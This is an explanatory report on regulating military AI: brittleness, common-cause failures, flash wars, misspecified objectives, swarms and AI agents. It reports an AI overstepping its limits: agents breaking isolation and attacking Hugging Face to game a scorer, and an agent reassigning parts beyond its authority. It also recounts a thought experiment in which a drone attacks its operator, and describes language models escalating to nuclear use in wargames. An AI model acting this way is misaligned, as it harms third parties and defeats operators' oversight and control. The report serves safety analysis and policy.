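# Regulating military AI to prevent sudden system-wide failures and unwanted autonomous behaviour

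## What military AI does, and what a framework has to prevent

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding targets in drone footage, steering a weapon over its last few hundred metres or planning supply. The US military was already using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to organise transport in the 1990s, but wider adoption dates from about 2017. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) puts world military spending on AI at $9.2 billion in 2023, twice the figure for 2022, and cites a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028.

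Military AI is hard to regulate because a system that performed well in trials can fail abruptly, sometimes in many copies at once, and a system in working order can do things nobody told it to do. Anyone drafting rules against these dangers first has to know what kind of system they are regulating, because each kind causes harm in a different way.

### Weapons, advisers and agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) uses nearly the same wording, as do campaigners in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). There is still considerable disagreement about what the definition covers, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this as a critical gap in American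 policy. Critics of the American definition complain that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. For a regulator, the important point is that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

Such weapons do not need AI in the modern sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that navies have had autonomous functions for decades, for example in the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

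On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and hit a wall. The debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. Human operators had sent the drone towards the station. Ukrainian officers and investigators believe its onboard software then picked the precise target, most likely propane tanks (IBTimes Australia, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). They point to the lack of communication antennas on recovered drones, a small Nvidia computer in the debris, and object-recognition software that the makers had left unencrypted, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

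The forensic evidence comes largely from one side of the war, although Nvidia confirmed what the component was. It is also fair to question whether the drone was autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cautions in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* that such Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. One could go further and argue that people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the point of impact. Under Directive 3000.09, the answer depends on whether an operator had selected that individual target or a specific group of targets. A general class, such as a particular model of tank, is too broad to count as a specific group. If the operators' instruction amounted to hitting any fuel tanks in the area, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

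Many Ukrainian drones fall on the other side of that line. They have a "target lock", which UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes, citing Business Insider. A person picks a target and marks it for the camera, and the guidance software keeps the drone on course even when jamming cuts the radio link. The American term for such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. Both sorts of drone may carry similar cameras and chips, and an outsider looking at the wreckage can't always tell how much a person had to do with the attack.

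A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and which uses convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, to recognise and classify possible targets in large volumes of battlefield data. A mistake in the output does harm only if somebody acts on it, but people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. For this reason, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls for closer oversight of advisory systems too. It argues that such software can shape a lethal decision without executing it, and that a strict definition of autonomous weapons would not cover it.

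AI agents are the newest kind of military AI. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It might write and run code, search files or probe a network. There is little public evidence that militaries use agents daily, and the examples are closer to research. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations autonomously, which is work for a planning staff.

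A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It covers coding assistants as well as agents. It also tells the department's components to share and reuse their code, which is sensible but means that a bug the reviewer misses may turn up in many places.

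### Why trained models are hard to predict

Older autonomous weapons follow rules that engineers wrote. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that loiters until it detects a radar and then dives into it, has simple tracking functions, and somebody who knows them can work out how it will respond to a given signal. Developers of a trained model instead feed it thousands of labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The result behaves like a rule, but nobody wrote it and nobody can simply read it from the numbers. Testing shows how well the rule works on images similar to the training set. Training doesn't determine what the output should be on other images, where it may depend on a shadow, background or camera angle that happened to accompany the label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the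 common term "brittleness" for the often rapid decline in performance that follows, and stress that a human observer might consider the change in the scene irrelevant. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Distribution shift is the difference, sometimes very slight, between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. CNA (2020), an American defence research organisation, cited a fatal crash in which a car's automated system failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a scene missing from its training data.

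In an older US Air Force case, developers trained a targeting system on sensor data from one vantage point and then ran it on data from another, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. More worrying, the system put its own success rate at 90 percent, according to the title of the original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A user who relied on that estimate would have had no reason to stop. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the 25 percent figure is not a guide to current systems. But the cause remains, because armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles, and they cannot send out a test fleet to collect more as a car company can.

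### Cliffs

Nuclear engineers call this pattern a "cliff edge effect". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary, in its 2022 interim edition, defines the term as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in a parameter, or a small variation in an input, causes an "abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another". A few extra centimetres of floodwater that reach the switchgear and cut all power would qualify, but an earthquake that flattens the plant would not, because the cause must be small.

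By analogy, a cliff in military AI is an abrupt, large loss of performance or control after a small change in conditions. The Air Force system fits this definition, unlike a camera that loses range gradually as fog thickens, which gives its operators time to notice and adapt.

The analogy is imperfect because reactor designers know most of the quantities that matter, such as pressure and temperature, while nobody has an equivalent list for a neural network that interprets images. Reactor designers can therefore calculate a margin between normal operation and the limits of safe operation. Testers of a neural network can only measure its performance over some range of targets, terrain, weather and interference, called the system's tested envelope, and treat everything outside that range as unknown.

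A systemic cliff is a cliff that affects many systems at once or spreads from one system or force to another. The simplest kind is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a model, a data source or a component. Military systems already commonly share parts. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer in at least two other types of Russian drone, the V2U and the MS001. This doesn't show that the drones share a model, but if they all ran the same recognition software, a scene that caused one to fail would probably cause the rest to fail on the same day.

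"Systemic cliff" is not an established term, and the military literature has no fixed word even for a cliff in a single system. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. In the *Policy Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Paul Scharre observed that systems with superhuman performance in some settings can "fail catastrophically in others". The American directive uses only the broad word "failure", which covers any degradation or loss of intended function, sudden or slow, so a rule that borrowed the word would treat a worn bearing and a collapsing classifier alike.

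### Unwanted autonomous behaviour

Unwanted autonomous behaviour is anything a system does that its commanders and operators did not order or foresee, and would have forbidden. For example, a patrol robot might classify a warning shot as an attack and return fire. All its parts would be working, and it would fire because of how its makers built and trained it.

Three other problems can look the same from the outside. In a malfunction, a part breaks or a program crashes, and the remedy is better engineering and maintenance. In enemy interference, an opponent jams, spoofs or hacks the system, and the remedy is mainly better protection. In the third case, the system correctly carries out an unlawful order, and the law has to deal with the person who gave it. The Zaporizhzhia strike may belong in this last group. If the people who launched the drone wanted it to hit fuel tanks at a petrol station,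 then it chose the target they intended, and the open question is whether they were entitled to order the strike. More testing might have helped the drone avoid the wall, but it would not have answered that question.

The categories sometimes overlap. An enemy decoy that fools a classifier is interference, but it works because of a weakness in the model that a harmless object might also have exposed. Directive 3000.09 largely avoids the problem by including malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It concentrates on one result, the "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This approach works for weapons but is less useful for an agent that deletes a logistics database or enters a network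 without permission, because no engagement takes place.

The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Any workable framework has to accept some trade-off of this kind, because no army will buy a weapon that is safe only because it never fires. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable before the system is in the field.

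### Which rules bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires every party to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, but it contains no test protocol or maximum error rate.

Weapons treaties bind the states that join them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers but none on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 its members agreed only to spend two more years working on an instrument that may or may not be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

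Political declarations create no legal duty. Mishra and colleagues, writing in late 2025, found several overlapping non-binding frameworks and no global agreement on military AI. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) are more hopeful about such soft law, arguing that principles agreed at a high level can gradually enter planning documents and training. They add that this takes deliberate effort, such as having a review board examine a project while it is still a concept.

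National directives bind the armed forces of the state that issues them. An American programme office must follow Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon can waive parts of it or rewrite it, and foreign governments cannot enforce it. Procurement contracts bind the companies that sign them, so a buyer can set testing, transparency and safety requirements that a supplier must meet to get the work.

Contracts take effect when a system is easiest to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in service. It therefore wants certification before a contract is awarded. This argument seems right about the model itself but is less convincing about how the model is used, since a commander can still decide where to deploy a system and for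 how long.

Taken together, the layers have an awkward shape. The rules with the greatest legal force contain the least detail about AI, while the detailed ones bind only one country's forces or one supplier, and the ministry that wrote them can usually change them. A framework meant to prevent cliffs and unwanted autonomous behaviour has to draw on several layers at once, and it has to answer these questions in roughly this order:

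1. Which systems does it cover, and does it reach decision-support systems and agents as well as weapons?
2. Who approves a system, and at what point can that person still refuse?
3. How do testers examine it, and against which conditions?
4. What limits apply in use, on place, duration, targets and numbers?
5. Who supervises it, and can that person understand and stop it in time?
6. What happens after an incident, to the system involved and to every other copy of it?

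## How sudden failures arise in one system, in many copies and between opposing forces

Sudden failures can arise when a single system meets conditions that nobody tested, when many copies share one flaw, or when the automated systems of opposing forces provoke each other. Investigators have reconstructed failures of single systems in detail, but the claim that a clash between two automated forces could run out of control rests on argument, simulations and an analogy with the stock market.

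### One system outside its tested envelope

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It entered service in 1984, long before modern AI, and follows rules that engineers wrote. In its semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in its automatic mode it fires unless somebody intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

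The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's software classified it as one. The profile was very broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The failure was sudden because a routine descent was enough to make the software classify a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

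Another check should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit gave no warning of some power failures. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) points out that this left the battery relying on a single source of identification.

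The crew had little information beyond the system's classification. A Patriot control station shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and the icon they saw stood for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no full picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

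US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004). This finding is uncomfortable for regulators because it means a crew could obey every rule and still shoot down an ally.

The second aircraft, shot down on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the accidents for the Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to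 prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker, with no missile to track, locked on to the Hornet, which happened to be nearby.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air defence systems shared too little data, so a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where crews engaged nine enemy missiles in a month while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

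The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. Suppose the software had recognised every enemy missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. Over the campaign it would have raised nine true alarms and about ten false ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more often than right. In a war with hundreds of enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, almost all of the same software's alarms would have been true. A tested envelope therefore has to include how common each kind of object is, as well as what the objects look like.

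Taking the automation away also carried a risk. After a Patriot shot down the Hornet, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. The Defense Science Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage.

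Researchers disagree considerably about whether such accidents are avoidable. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats them as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems where one fault quickly leads to the next. Testers cannot try every combination of faults. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the 20 million lines of software in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

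*Machine Failing* (2024) instead uses the Patriot shoot-downs as evidence that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley's experience supports this view. In 1992, eleven years before the shoot-downs, he wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and one of the Army's lead technical investigators later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. That makes it hard to call the accidents unforeseeable. But Scharre's argument still applies to failures that nobody has described yet, so a framework has to correct known weaknesses and limit the damage from unknown ones.

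The board of inquiry could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, which nobody can do with a trained model. Scharre describes an experiment in which image classifiers labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Tuning can also narrow the range of conditions in which a model works well without anyone noticing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well at one trial site may make it perform worse elsewhere, even in environments that were in its training data.

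### One flaw in many copies

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line, according to a retired Air Force general whom Scharre cites. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Having eight aircraft gave no protection, because they all had the same software and crossed the same line.

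Large numbers make a force safer only if its munitions fail independently of each other. Then, if one munition in a hundred goes wrong, the other 99 can still do the job.

If 200 munitions share one recognition model, and each has one engagement per mission with a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object, a mission has an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 errors. If the errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. About 13 percent of missions then have no errors, more than 98 percent have five or fewer, and the chance of 20 or more is roughly 3 in 100 trillion.

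Now suppose the errors share one cause, such as an unusual pattern of snow and shadow that appears in 1 mission out of 100. On that mission all 200 munitions err, and on the other 99 none do. The average is still 0.01 × 200 = 2 errors per mission, and each munition still errs in 1 percent of its engagements.

| | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per mission | 2 | 2 |
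| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 19.9 |
| Missions with no errors | 13% | 99% |
| Missions with 20 or more errors | about 3 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| Worst mission likely in practice | fewer than 10 errors | 200 errors |

A rule that sets a maximum average error rate would not distinguish between the two forces. The difference would matter to a commander, because an army can investigate an accident involving two stray munitions, while 200 stray munitions could destroy a friendly unit or start a war.

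Real systems fall between fully independent errors and fully shared ones. For *n* munitions with error rate *p*, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two munitions. With 200 munitions, a correlation of just 0.05 makes the variance about eleven times as large as with independent errors. If the error rate is 1% and only a tenth of each munition's errors come from the shared cause, all 200 would still fail together once in 1,000 missions.

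The shared cause is also easy to miss. Suppose testers run 50 full missions, or 10,000 engagements. If errors were independent, they would see about 100 failures and have a good idea of the problem. With the shared cause, there is a 60 percent chance that they would see none. They would need 299 missions for a 95 percent chance of meeting the bad condition at least once. Finding the problem depends on how many different conditions they test, and more engagements under the same conditions add very little.

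The calculation assumes that the bad condition turns up by chance, but in war an enemy may look for it. Once the enemy has found a decoy or paint pattern that fools one munition, it can use it against all of them, and the failure may then happen on every mission instead of 1 in 100 until somebody changes the model.

Scharre proposes considering the damage that all weapons of one type could do together before anyone could stop them. The damage a single weapon could do depends on its explosive power, the targets and surroundings, its rate of fire, its ammunition and range, and the delay before a person can step in. The total also depends on how many are operating at once. A flaw that would be tolerable in ten drones may be unacceptable in ten thousand, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

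People who rely on similar equipment and training can all make the same error, so they check each other much less reliably than people with separate sources of information. In the Hornet case, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Backup machines can also fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators because they stood in low-lying areas behind the same flood walls.

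### Opposing systems and the flash war argument

Sudden failures can also arise between two opposing forces. In a "flash war", their automated systems would react to each other so fast that fighting started or spread before anybody had decided that it should. Scharre is the best-known proponent of the argument that this could happen. Some of its premises are stronger than others.

The argument starts from the premise that states will let machines respond without waiting for people, because the slower side would lose. This has already happened in missile defence, as the Patriot's automatic mode shows. States may also have a political motive. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites, suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. But the Air Force took control back from the Patriot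 crews as soon as the accidents became embarrassing. The premise is much more convincing for shooting down a missile already in the air than for deciding to attack.

The argument also assumes that nobody can predict how the two sides' systems will interact. This assumption seems to me the strongest part.

Each side keeps its software secret, and opposing forces do not test their systems together. Scharre contrasts this with a nuclear power station, where everyone involved wants the plant to run safely. Military systems have to work against people who are trying to make them fail.

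Unpredictable behaviour is dangerous only if it escalates, and that is the weakest part of the argument. Two patrol robots that each return fire after a warning shot could turn one shot into a battle, but two systems that shoot only at incoming missiles would stop when the missiles stopped. Whether a clash escalates or dies out depends on the rules each side programmed or trained into its systems, and no general law makes escalation more likely.

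Another premise is that people would be unable to step in. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had very little time, but enough to notice that the warning made no sense. The Patriot crew had a minute and less information than Petrov, and an exchange between machines might leave people no time to step in.

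Finally, no authority above the two sides can stop them. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent.

The comparison with markets comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced the fall to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers left.

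At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, so the pause did not end the crash on its own. The episode shows that ordinary programs, each following its instructions, can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, and that a very short interruption can be enough to stop the feedback loop.

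War is more dangerous than this in some ways and less dangerous in others. The exchange could pause all trading in the futures because every trade went through its computers, but two armies share no system that could pause them both. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards, and nobody can undo a missile strike. A pause that calms a market might, in war, give an enemy time to reload. On the other hand, weapons have to travel and they run out, whereas a trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. A border clash between drones could plausibly be over before a general heard about it. A full-scale war within seconds is much less plausible, at least with conventional weapons, because somebody still has to move troops and supplies. The more realistic danger is that leaders learn of casualties from a clash that neither side ordered and feel they have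 to retaliate.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders took advice from a language model at that point, its tendency to escalate or de-escalate would matter. Several researchers have tried to measure this tendency with wargames. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at first to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear ones.

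Those models are now obsolete. But Fujimoto and Benz also describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, and found similar results despite the models' better reasoning.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

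The games can be criticised for rewarding escalation. A player who has to win a nuclear crisis, has nuclear options and loses nothing if a city is destroyed may well use them. The models have also learned from many histories, strategy papers and thrillers, which give more space to crises that escalate than to those that end quietly. These are good reasons not to treat the 95 percent figure as a forecast of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but weaker reasons to ignore the experiments altogether, since the models in the 2024 study also had violent options and mostly chose peaceful ones. A better test would have experienced officers and officials play the same games under the same rules, and would then change the rewards to see whether the models' choices changed too.

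For a regulator, a model that escalates rarely and suddenly is more worrying than one that is always aggressive, because military staff would soon notice constant aggression and stop using the model. The common-cause problem applies here too. If several headquarters consult copies of one model, their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is good. If the opposing side uses the same model, or one trained on much the same text, both sides could receive the same bad advice in the same crisis.

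## How a system comes to act against its operators' intent

Unwanted autonomous behaviour can arise in several ways. A system's designers may have left something out of its objective, or its training may have produced a goal they did not intend. The system may have changed since it was approved, or it may behave differently in a group than on its own. An AI agent with access to other software may also go beyond the task its user set. A precaution against one problem often does not protect against the others, so a regulator has to know which ones a given system is prone to.

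### Objectives with something missing

Many military programs search for the option with the best score. Suppose an air-defence program chooses when to shoot at incoming attack drones, and its engineers told it to maximise the chance of a hit. The chance is 95 percent while a drone is over a river and 97 percent a few seconds later, when it is over a town. The program therefore always waits and fires over the town, and the wreckage falls on houses. Because the engineers left debris out of the score, any gain in the chance of a hit, however small, outweighs any amount of damage on the ground.

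The engineers wanted something like *p* − λ*d*, where *p* is the chance of a hit, *d* is the expected harm from debris, and λ is how much hit probability the commander would give up to avoid one unit of harm. They wrote only *p*. Adding the missing term is easy once somebody notices the problem, but somebody must also choose a value for λ, and few commanders would want to do that.

A more powerful search makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 1,000 gets a very high score by exploiting a gap in the objective. A program that compares ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one and will recommend it. A faster computer could therefore cause unwanted behaviour in planning software that had worked well for years, even if nobody changed its objective.

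### Goals that training gets wrong

A system can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, even when the training objective is correct. Suppose developers train an escort drone by rewarding it whenever it stays with the convoy commander's vehicle. In every exercise, the commander happens to ride in the first vehicle. Following the commander and following the first vehicle then earn the same reward, so nothing in the training favours the rule the developers intended. On a real mission, the commander's vehicle turns back to help a damaged truck, and the drone flies on with the vehicle that is now in front.

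AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The drone recognises every vehicle and flies well, so operators looking for a malfunction would not find one. This differs from the brittleness of an image classifier that mistakes one object for another. More exercises would help only if some put the commander somewhere other than the first vehicle, so the developers would have to think of the wrong rule before they could train it away.

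### Systems that change after approval

Some systems keep learning while they are in service. For example, camera software at a guard post might store an image as an example of an intruder whenever a guard confirms an alarm. Tired guards confirm almost everything, so the software learns from its own guesses as if they were correct. If this lowered the confidence it needs for an alarm by one percentage point a week, the threshold would fall from 95 percent to 75 percent in 20 weeks. Inspectors who compared each version only with the previous one would see little change and pass them all. To detect the overall change, they would have to compare the latest version with the one originally approved.

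US Army Cyber Command already retrains its AI agents while they are in use. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more autonomy, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now a human checks all the work. Widening autonomy step by step is sensible, but retraining changes the agents as their autonomy grows, so a good record before retraining is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave afterwards. A ban on changing mission parameters by machine learning during use might not cover this practice, because people decide on the retraining.

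### Swarms

In a swarm, drones coordinate with their neighbours, without a central controller directing each one. Suppose a drone flies to a spot if its own camera detects a target there, and sometimes if it sees a neighbour heading there. Both rules are reasonable, but if each drone that sets off draws *R* others after it on average, and *R* is below 1, one false detection will send an average of 1/(1 − *R*) drones to the spot, including the first.

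Suppose that in trials each drone can draw in four neighbours, each of which follows with a probability of 0.2. Then *R* is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a false detection diverts five drones on average. In battle the commander packs the drones more closely, so that each can draw in eight. *R* is now 1.6, the movement no longer dies out reliably, and a single false detection can pull most of the swarm to one spot and leave the rest of the area unwatched. This simple model ignores the overlap between neighbourhoods, which would slow the spread. But it shows how a swarm's behaviour can change sharply when *R* passes 1, even though every drone still obeys the rules that its testers approved, so examining one drone would not reveal the problem.

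### Agents that exceed their task

Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to find out why a brigade's spare parts are late. The agent discovers that the parts are in a depot, reserved for another unit, and that its login lets it change the reservation. It does so, and the other unit's vehicles stay in the workshop.

The officer had asked for an explanation. The agent had the access needed to move the parts but no authority to do so, and most computer systems check only access. Human clerks often have more access than authority too, but they usually know the difference from training and custom, and they can get into trouble for overstepping. An agent has only its training and its instructions, and people rarely write down everything they don't want.

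### The 2023 story of the drone and its operator

The best-known example of military AI attacking its own side is a simulated test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. The society's summary, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, described a simulation in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and a human gave the final "go/no go". In this account, training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the drone treated the human's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator in the simulation.

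The story spread quickly. Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" (Aviacionline, 2023). He said the Air Force had never run it and had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that this outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it does illustrate an incomplete objective. If a drone earns points only for missile sites, it misses out on points when an operator forbids a strike, and nothing in the score protects the operator. A penalty for harming the operator would still leave the radio mast unprotected.

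But an incomplete objective gives the drone a reason to kill its operator only if the drone may fire unless somebody stops it. If it needs explicit approval before each strike, it gains nothing by killing the only person who can give it. Designers can therefore remove the incentive by requiring approval for every strike, although the drone then cannot strike when the enemy jams its radio link.

The drone's software would also have to connect the operator with the refusals. A drone that learns by trial and error can do this only if the simulator contains an operator it can hit, and a simulator for attacks on missile sites might well not contain one. A modern language model could make the connection from a written description of the mission, without any trials, so the scenario is somewhat more plausible for an agent built in 2026 than for drone software in 2023. Hamilton was right that one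 can find this flaw by thinking about it, but only an experiment could show how often real training would produce it.

### General-purpose agents in 2026

Much better evidence comes from general-purpose language models rather than weapons. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

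OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of computer-security exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

Many of these agents, roughly 30 to 40 percent by the exercise makers' estimate, had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. They could pass the test only by breaking the rules, so their objective differed from what their operators wanted, as it does for the air-defence program that lets wreckage fall on the town. OpenAI's prompts had made clear that each agent should use only one specified weakness in its target, so the problem was not a missing instruction.

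The agents also behaved as a group in ways that their individual tasks do not explain. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Some ruined their own chance of passing in order to gather information for the rest, which is odd for a program optimising only its own score. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that is the cause, a useful habit carried over into a setting where nobody wanted it, much as the escort drone's did. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether training caused the behaviour, because that was outside their remit.

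Their findings have other limits. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

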